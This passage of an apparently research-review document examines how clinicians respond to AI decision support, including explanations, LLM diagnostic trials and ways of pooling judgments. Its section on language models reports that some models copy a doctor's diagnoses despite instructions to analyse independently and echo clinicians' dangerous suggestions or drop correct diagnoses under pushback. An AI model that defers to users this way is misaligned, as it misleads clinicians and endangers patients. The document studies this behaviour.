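If lactate were normal, the model's predicted risk would fall by 20 points, from 34% to 14%, not by the 15 points a doctor might infer from "lactate +15". The 15-point figure may be much further from the effect that lowering lactate would have on the patient's actual risk. High lactate is mainly a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and removing it from the blood would not restore the oxygen.

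Mistaking a listed factor for a cause is more dangerous when the factor is a treatment. The sickest patients receive the most vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A model can therefore learn that a high dose predicts death, and the dose will be listed as raising the patient's risk. Cutting the dose would lower the risk score but could kill the patient.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) gives a similar warning about a model whose lists include snacking and how often patients eat. The model's SHAP rankings may reflect the particular model and the small patient sample, so they are not firm evidence of what drives remission.

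A list can still help a clinician check the advice. If lactate tops the list because someone mistyped the result, a doctor who knows the patient may notice. But clinicians may also like lists for confirming what they already think. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because its top factor, a blood marker of heart strain, was the one they would have guessed. Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was.

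### Intensive care doctors choosing drug doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether a list of factors changes treatment. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor judged four practice cases and then 12 more. In each of the other 12, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of five factors.

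| Information added | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice and factors | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

*Average difference from the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without advice*

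The AI's recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding a list of contributing factors had no further effect. Doctors took about as long with the list (83 seconds per case) as without it (79 seconds), so they probably did not study it for long.

The table doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues. The AI gave one exact dose, while the colleagues' choices were shown as a spread of doses, and the two sources recommended different amounts. The figures also include any changes away from the advice. Sepsis has no agreed best dose, so the experiment cannot separate over-reliance from appropriate reliance.

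The list was also a weak explanation of the dose. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends a dose for each group. The five factors were the measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average. They showed why the patient belonged in the group, but not why that group should receive a particular dose. Several doctors said the factors did not seem physiologically plausible. A list that explained the dose might have influenced the doctors more.

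Doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, about 2 out of 5, and these ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. In the much smaller pregnancy-dating study, however, higher ratings were associated with greater improvement.

Doctors' experience made little difference to how closely they followed the AI's advice. There was no relationship for fluid, and more experienced doctors chose vasopressor doses very slightly closer to the AI's (the correlation between experience and distance from the advice was −0.09).

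### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

The same team then made some of the advice deliberately unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. They chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation beside four explanations, including a list of contributing factors, and could then change the doses.

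Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. Doctors may have recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge and seen little need to ask how the AI had reached it. Their ratings of the explanations were again unrelated to how much they looked at them.

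A written interpretation may influence doctors more than a chart. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood transfusion before and after seeing AI advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with SHAP values and a clinical explanation than with SHAP values alone or no explanation. As with the chest X-ray readers, doctors who accept more of the AI's advice may also accept more of its mistakes.

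### Insulin doses with secretly shuffled explanations

Replacing an explanation with nonsense is a direct way to find out whether doctors read it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Four junior clinicians (one to three years' experience) and four senior ones (at least four years) first chose doses for 40 cases unaided. They then judged the cases again with the AI's dose, and a third time with the dose and a list of factors. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

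| | Unaided | AI dose | AI dose and factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Showing the factors with the dose reduced the average error by 0.12 units, or about one unit in every eight doses, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over showing the dose alone. He and colleagues suggest that these explanations may sometimes be indispensable, because accuracy improved significantly over unaided work only when clinicians saw them. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between showing and omitting the explanations could be due to chance, and the explanations always came last. Junior clinicians improved significantly, but senior ones did not.

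In 10 cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the list so each amount appeared beside the wrong factor. For example, a true list might show high blood sugar raising the dose by two units and poor kidney function lowering it by one, while a shuffled list might show high blood sugar lowering the dose. The recommended dose and the general look of the list stayed the same. If clinicians were merely reassured by having an explanation, the shuffled list should have worked as well as the true one.

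The benefit from explanations shrank and in some cases became a harm, especially for junior clinicians, so at least some clinicians must have read the content. This is better evidence of reading than most experiments provide, although it comes from eight people and ten cases.

The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score, which makes it harder to tell whether the result shows a benefit or a danger. If only confidence fell, clinicians may have noticed that the explanation was nonsense and sensibly kept a good dose, but if accuracy fell, the bad explanation led them to a worse one. The experiment also paired false explanations with the model's usual advice, so it does not show whether a true explanation helps clinicians reject a wrong dose.

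### When developers edit the explanation but not the model

He and colleagues had also adjusted the true lists to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The first version of the software listed this combination as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added a rule, the final version listed the combination as a reason to give more.

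The rule changed the explanation and left the dosing model as it was. The software chooses the amounts on the list by minimising a total of the form

mismatch with the model + λ₁ × breach of rule 1 + λ₂ × breach of rule 2 + …

where each λ sets how strongly a rule counts. A larger λ produces a list that looks more sensible to doctors but may match the model less closely. Under expert review, the share of listed items with the right factor, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

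If the first version misdescribed the model, the rules may have corrected the error. But if the model treated rising blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, the rules hid a dangerous fault from the clinicians who were supposed to find it. Experts could give a higher score in either case. Developers could test which happened by changing the blood sugar value and checking whether the recommended dose moves in the direction the list implies.

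### An interactive display for kidney disease and pregnancy

Clinicians might check a model more thoroughly if they could explore its reasons. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which plots a patient's predicted risk over time beside a searchable list of factors. Clinicians can select a factor to add its history to the plot, and a language model writes a summary.

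Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, took part. Those in nephrology (kidney medicine) predicted whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and those in obstetrics predicted premature birth. Each judged five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the records.

| | Ordinary records | AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
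| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy (eight nephrology staff) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

Workload fell and confidence rose, but the change in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 25 correct answers out of 40 without AICare and 29 out of 40 with it. The study had no advice-only arm, so the lower workload could have come from the prediction, the plots or the written summary as much as from the factors.

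Some clinicians inspected the reasons and found faults. One chief physician noticed that the summary cited digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Another doctor was surprised by the weight AICare gave to sodium and a hormone that regulates calcium, and said it would prompt a literature search. Explanations are meant to encourage this kind of scrutiny, but the study did not measure whether it led anyone to override a wrong prediction.

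Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians examined points on the risk curve more often than juniors (an average of 2.1 times against 0.6) and moved more often between past trends and current results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors tested the AI's logic, while juniors used the display to structure their analysis. The five seniors' correct answers rose from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the three juniors' fell from 11 to 9 out of 15.

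Both comparisons depend on the same three staff classed as junior, and two of them may not have been junior. The researchers define the group as having five years' experience or less, but only one of the eight nephrology staff meets that definition. The group sizes make sense if the other two were nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience. The recordings may therefore show a difference between doctors and nurses, and they add little to the evidence on seniority from image reading.

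### Sleep scorers and a comparison between different patients

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reported a large benefit from explanations, but the study's design does not isolate their effect. Eight professional scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The explained version of the AI showed which signals had mattered, but also added confidence scores and the threshold for marking an event. Each condition also used a different patient's recording, and the AI performed better on some recordings than others.

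| When scorers saw the AI | Explained | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scoring by hand | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| After scoring by hand | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

*F1 scores*

The researchers' main result is a 30% improvement from explanations when scorers used the AI to check their own work. That figure compares the ratios in the last column, which are higher partly because the AI did worse on the explained recording. The scorers' own scores improved by about 13%. When they used the AI from the start, their scores were lower with explanations. These scores measure agreement with the labels used to train the AI. Against a consensus of human scorers, people did no better with the AI than without it (0.57 in both cases).

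Scorers took about twice as long with explanations, but they rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 without explanations. A summary chart showed that the model relied most on breathing and pulse, although the scoring guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One scorer remarked that the AI used very different data than a human evaluator would, and another suggested giving brain waves priority. Breathing and pulse often change during an arousal, so the model's reliance on them may have been reasonable, but scorers could not tell from the chart.

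## Diagnosing with a language model in randomized trials

A doctor using a chatbot can ask it for its reasons, the evidence against a diagnosis or other diseases that would fit, whereas the sleep scorers who wondered why the AI relied on breathing and pulse had only a chart. An early randomized trial found almost no difference in diagnosis between doctors with a chatbot and doctors without one, although those with a chatbot should do better if such questions expose weak reasoning.

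### Fifty doctors with and without GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors in general specialties to two groups. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. One group could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4, a leading model when the trial ran in late 2023. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients.

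For each patient, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers out of 19 without knowing who had written them.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
| Findings that oppose them | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
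| Next steps | 2 |

Most of the points are for laying out the evidence. A doctor who got everything right except the final diagnosis would score 89%, while one who named the right disease but left out all the opposing findings would score at most 68%.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The odds of a better final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit for final diagnosis.

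The researchers also tested GPT-4 without a doctor on the six cases, three times each, and its median score was 92%. The doctors gained little from having access to a model that outscored them by a wide margin.

### Why access to a stronger model helped so little

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors did not know how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 each case together with the questions, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting. Doctors who used ChatGPT more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while less frequent users scored about the same either way. This difference fits the explanation, but the interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16 points.

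The doctors may also have used GPT-4 like a search engine. A doctor who asks which diseases cause a purple rash and joint pain gets a general list. GPT-4 can't weigh the patient's other symptoms and test results unless the doctor supplies them. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived used GPT-4, but they may not have asked it to diagnose the patient.

A third possibility is that GPT-4 named the right disease but the doctors kept their own diagnosis. This would be under-reliance, as with the physicians who did not rank the AI's correct skin diagnoses first. The trial did not record what doctors thought before they opened the chatbot, so its scores cannot show how often this happened. The transcripts could help show whether GPT-4 named the right disease and the doctor left it out, which would be under-reliance, or whether GPT-4 never named it because of what the doctor had asked.

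The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because GPT-4 can fill in every box in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out findings that seem obvious.

People with less knowledge can gain much more just from having access to a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without. The students probably had fewer firm opinions to defend, but the cases and scoring also differed from those in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

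### An AI that compares its diagnosis with the doctor's

Some of the same researchers then built a system meant to solve these problems. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions but did not retrain it. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so the AI always had the full history and produced a diagnosis.

Seventy US doctors worked on the same six vignettes between December 2024 and January 2025, and graders used the same 19-point scale. The researchers assigned doctors to one of two workflows:

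- **AI-first (27 doctors).** The doctor pasted in the case and saw the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. A comparison of the two opinions was available afterwards.
- **Human-first (43 doctors).** The doctor answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case together with that answer. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by the comparison, and the doctor could revise the answer.

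The comparison table listed possible diagnoses and showed whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, with short comments on the evidence for and against it. In either workflow, doctors could then ask the AI anything.

| | Average score | Gain over doctors without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
| Human-first | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI-first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) |
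| AI alone | 87% | – |

According to the article's summary, the AI alone scored 90%, which appears to be the median. Neither group of doctors scored significantly differently from the AI.

The trial had no separate control group, so the score without AI comes from the human-first group's first answers. Part of that group's gain could come from taking a second look at the case. The second look probably does not explain the whole gain, since the AI-first group gained at least as much without answering twice.

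Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial. They may be right, but no group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the improvement came from the comparison table or from simply pasting in the whole case. The doctors were also more used to generative AI. About 39% used it every week, compared with 16% of participants in the earlier trial.

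With the language model's help, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in the human-first group rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%).

### Whether the order mattered

AI-first doctors scored 3.0 points higher overall than human-first doctors, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so a smaller difference in either direction remains possible.

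On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). These parts most affect a patient, but this was one of several secondary comparisons and the interval almost reaches zero. The result justifies testing the order again and doesn't support the common advice that doctors should always answer first. It also doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, and GPT-4 did well on these six cases.

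### When the AI copies the doctor's diagnosis

In the human-first order, the AI reads the doctor's answer before writing its own, a drawback that a fixed explanation does not have. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, so the researchers checked whether it had.

The researchers took 29 cases from each workflow and counted how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three appeared in 48% of human-first cases, but in only 3% of cases where the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

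The comparison table could therefore mislead a doctor. A diagnosis labelled as coming from both the doctor and the AI looks like independent agreement, but the AI may have taken it from the doctor.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's errors affect AI recommendations. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, mostly from 2025, along with notes from a simulated clinician. The clinician's list of diagnoses included the right one in one condition and omitted it in the other, where the suggested next steps were also poor or dangerous.

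Good notes raised the share of AI lists that contained the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although some of the gain came from copying. Misleading notes lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, while Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning was almost unaffected. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the suggested steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

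When the clinician's notes in the prompt began with a statement of uncertainty, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. Doctors could also write down their own diagnosis and give the model only the case, so that neither first opinion influences the other.

### What a doctor can learn by arguing with the AI

Lopez and colleagues also simulated a clinician disagreeing with a model. After the model had chosen a diagnosis, the clinician argued for a different one and gave reasons. The clinician argued for the right disease when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

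| Model | Wrong at first, changed to the right diagnosis | Right at first, changed to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

A doctor who challenges GPT-4o learns little from its agreement, because it agrees almost every time. GPT-5 in its reasoning modes was about four times as likely to change its diagnosis when the doctor was right as when the doctor was wrong, so a change is informative. But it usually kept its diagnosis even when that diagnosis was wrong, so its keeping the diagnosis is only weak evidence that the doctor is mistaken. The doctor would have to know how the model tends to respond to challenges in order to interpret its answer, and changing one setting was enough to move GPT-5 from one pattern towards the other.

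A clinician's reasons for a wrong diagnosis can affect how often a model abandons a right one, but the direction of the effect differs between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right answer in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases when given reasons and in 74% when not.

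Asking for the evidence against every diagnosis on the list should be safer than arguing for one, because the question does not reveal what the doctor believes. It can also turn up facts that the doctor can check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever. When a doctor objected, it replied that the recorded temperature, 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), was not technically a fever. That reply proves little by itself, because such models readily agree with objections, but the doctor could confirm the temperature in the case notes. If a doctor asks how the AI reached its diagnosis, the answer is harder to check, because it is newly written text that may not match the original calculation.

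These trials do not isolate the value of asking the AI questions. That would require comparing doctors who could question the AI with doctors who saw the same analysis but could not reply. The nearest evidence comes from the human-first group, in which 14 of 43 doctors never wrote anything beyond the required input. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading the AI's analysis, so the AI could influence them without dialogue.

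### Checking the AI's sources

A doctor can also check an AI's answer against the documents it cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions and saw the answers of a system built on the model Llama 4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then revise their own.

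Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

| Doctor's judgement of the passages | Good corrections accepted | Right answers kept against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors nearly always rejected a wrong answer when they found no support for it, which is how inspection should work. But when a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, just as the features cited for the benign mole were real but ambiguous.

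The study was not randomized, and every doctor saw the passages. Doctors also judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some who were already inclined to accept it may have been readier to see the passages as supporting it. Doctors' judgements of support were correlated with their decisions, but this does not show that the passages caused the errors.

### Wrong suggestions during a live consultation

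*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a randomized experiment to separate over-reliance from mistakes doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions on screen in only some.

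Doctors included the right disease among their three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the AI's suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and in 38.8% if they could not. Doctors would therefore have made many of these mistakes anyway, and seeing the suggestion may have added about 17 percentage points.

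That increase was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19). The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors had no other reference material, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Even so, the hidden suggestions make this a better measure of over-reliance than counting matches alone.

### Trials with real patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without an AI tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The tool used GPT-4o to check their notes in the background and raised a red alert when the model classified something in them as wrong or harmful. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led to a referral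 for a child who would otherwise "have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Such cases did not produce a clear overall benefit among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest effect.

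Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those decisions concerned advice rated safe and appropriate, so the clinicians' main error appears to have been relying on the advice too little.

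Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in clinicians' notes appropriate when the clinicians had the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors. But because reviewers see only what the clinician wrote down, better notes don't necessarily mean that patients received better care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

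The health workers changed their diagnoses for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%, and they reported that the AI had helped in 95% of encounters. But the doctors found a missing diagnosis in about 43% of plans both before and after the feedback, and some kind of error in 64% before and 63% after. For a selected group of 59 patients, academic doctors who read only the notes found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, while the doctors who had met those patients found no significant change.

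The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient. For tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's plan as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and they chose the useful ones only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They could question or reject any advice and had learned in training that it might be wrong, yet they reported an AI error in only 0.5% of encounters.

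Part of the difficulty was missing information. When the researchers gave the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

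## Whether a doctor and an AI together beat the better of the two

In most experiments so far, doctors did better when they saw AI advice. But where researchers also reported the AI's own score, doctors with AI advice usually did no better than the AI alone. Research on people working with AI in other fields shows a similar pattern and suggests that the result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

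### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper uses Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is a difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

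People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46, or 0.39 when the researchers analysed those experiments separately). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and AI accuracy on two tasks. People and AI together did better than either alone on one task, but not on the other.

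| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. Part of the result may also come from how well people do without the AI. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision, and people tend to stay close to their own answers. With AI, participants gained 14 points on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds, but on hotel reviews they started so far behind the AI that they still scored below it.

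Explanations made no significant difference. The pair's result relative to the better partner alone was −0.25 in comparisons with explanations and −0.21 in those without. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different experiments, so it is weaker than evidence from a study with an advice-only arm, but it agrees with the small effects in the clinical studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not analyse medicine separately. The participants in the studies they reviewed included doctors diagnosing skin cancer and choosing antidepressants, but also crowd workers and students, so the averages are only a rough guide to clinical work.

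*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, examined generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed.

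Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such association for gains over the better of the person and the AI. Explanations would produce this pattern if they merely persuaded people to follow a stronger AI, though the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

### Pooling separate diagnoses

A doctor who receives advice from an AI has to judge whether it is right. Pooling avoids this step because the doctor and the AI each make a diagnosis without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule combines the two.

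*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested pooling diagnoses from doctors and AI on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on such cases. The researchers had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and gave the same cases to five language models, all now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

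The rule for combining ranked lists of diagnoses gives each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. It multiplies the points from each list by a weight based on the accuracy of the list's source, then adds them up for each diagnosis. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. In this invented example, three lists rank possible diagnoses for a patient with sudden breathlessness.

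| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 (weight 1) | Doctor 2 (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Pneumonia | – | – | 1st: 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Heart failure | 1st: 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| Asthma | – | 1st: 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

The blood clot, the correct diagnosis, comes first in the combined ranking even though none of the three sources ranked it first. It got points from every list. The sources made different mistakes, so the points for wrong diagnoses were split among several.

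The real data showed a similar pattern. Adding a single physician's list improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The weakest model improved the most and the strongest the least. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The AI's list left out the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When physicians and models were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis, but the models often made the same errors as each other.

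The most reliable model missed 34 cases in 100, and a physician could supply the right diagnosis in at most 13 of them, which also limits what pooling could add. No rule would recover all 13, since the correct source isn't known when the lists are combined. Zöller and colleagues consider their gains an upper estimate for real practice, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones. They also pooled the lists by computer afterwards, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept the result.

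Pooling people's judgments improves accuracy less when they make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes raised this to 70.5%, but would have reached 75.6% if the participants' errors had been independent.

A fixed rule can also combine the AI's estimate with the clinician's. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that looks for a missing corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. It averages the AI's probability with the clinician's confidence, giving the AI 70% of the weight when the clinician is junior and 50% when the clinician is senior. If the AI gives a 70% chance of an abnormality and the clinician gives 20%, the combined score is 55% with a junior and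 45% with a senior, so the same disagreement could lead to opposite diagnoses.

Senior doctors scored 96.8% alone and 98.1% combined with the AI, while the AI alone scored 97%. With 100 test cases, the combination's lead over the AI is about one case. The AI's score is also an average across several datasets, while the combined score comes from one, so this is weak evidence that the combination beats either alone.

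Doctors' lists can also help a model if it reads them before answering. Lam, Calvo Latorre, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 35 hospital cases in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance*. Combined lists from several physicians made the models more accurate, but a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. A model that reads a doctor's list can copy the doctor's mistakes, as GPT-4o often did in the tests by Lopez and colleagues, so the pooled opinions are no longer independent.

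### Asking a second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simpler rule. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

The researchers simulated this rule with ten existing datasets. In the four medical ones, dermatologists had judged skin lesions or doctors had looked for growths in colonoscopy videos. The rule did better than ordinary AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

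The table shows why, using the average rates for the roughly 34% of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who resolves the disagreement | Right when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when the AI was wrong (13 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 15 | 6 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, so they avoided the AI's errors but missed many good corrections. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The rule therefore reduces under-reliance but makes the AI's errors more likely to go uncorrected, so it would not help a hospital worried about a hidden fault in a model. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

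Berger and colleagues also compared the rule with explained advice, and the rule was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. One comparison used melanoma data from Chanda and colleagues, who had found that dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone. The rule raised accuracy 3 points above that with advice alone.

The rule took up a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, and the benefit depended on how well that person performed. Low performers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when a high performer broke the ties, but lost about one point when another low performer did. A hospital could have junior doctors read every case and bring in senior doctors only when the junior doctor and the AI disagree.

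The rule also stops helping once the AI is far ahead. If the doctors' accuracy is p, the AI's is a, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

p² + 2ap(1 − p)

If the doctors are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, this gives a combined accuracy of 82.6%, which beats both. With a 95% accurate AI, it gives 88.9%, so the hospital would do better to use the AI alone. For these doctors, that becomes true once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 84%.

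### Letting the system choose who answers

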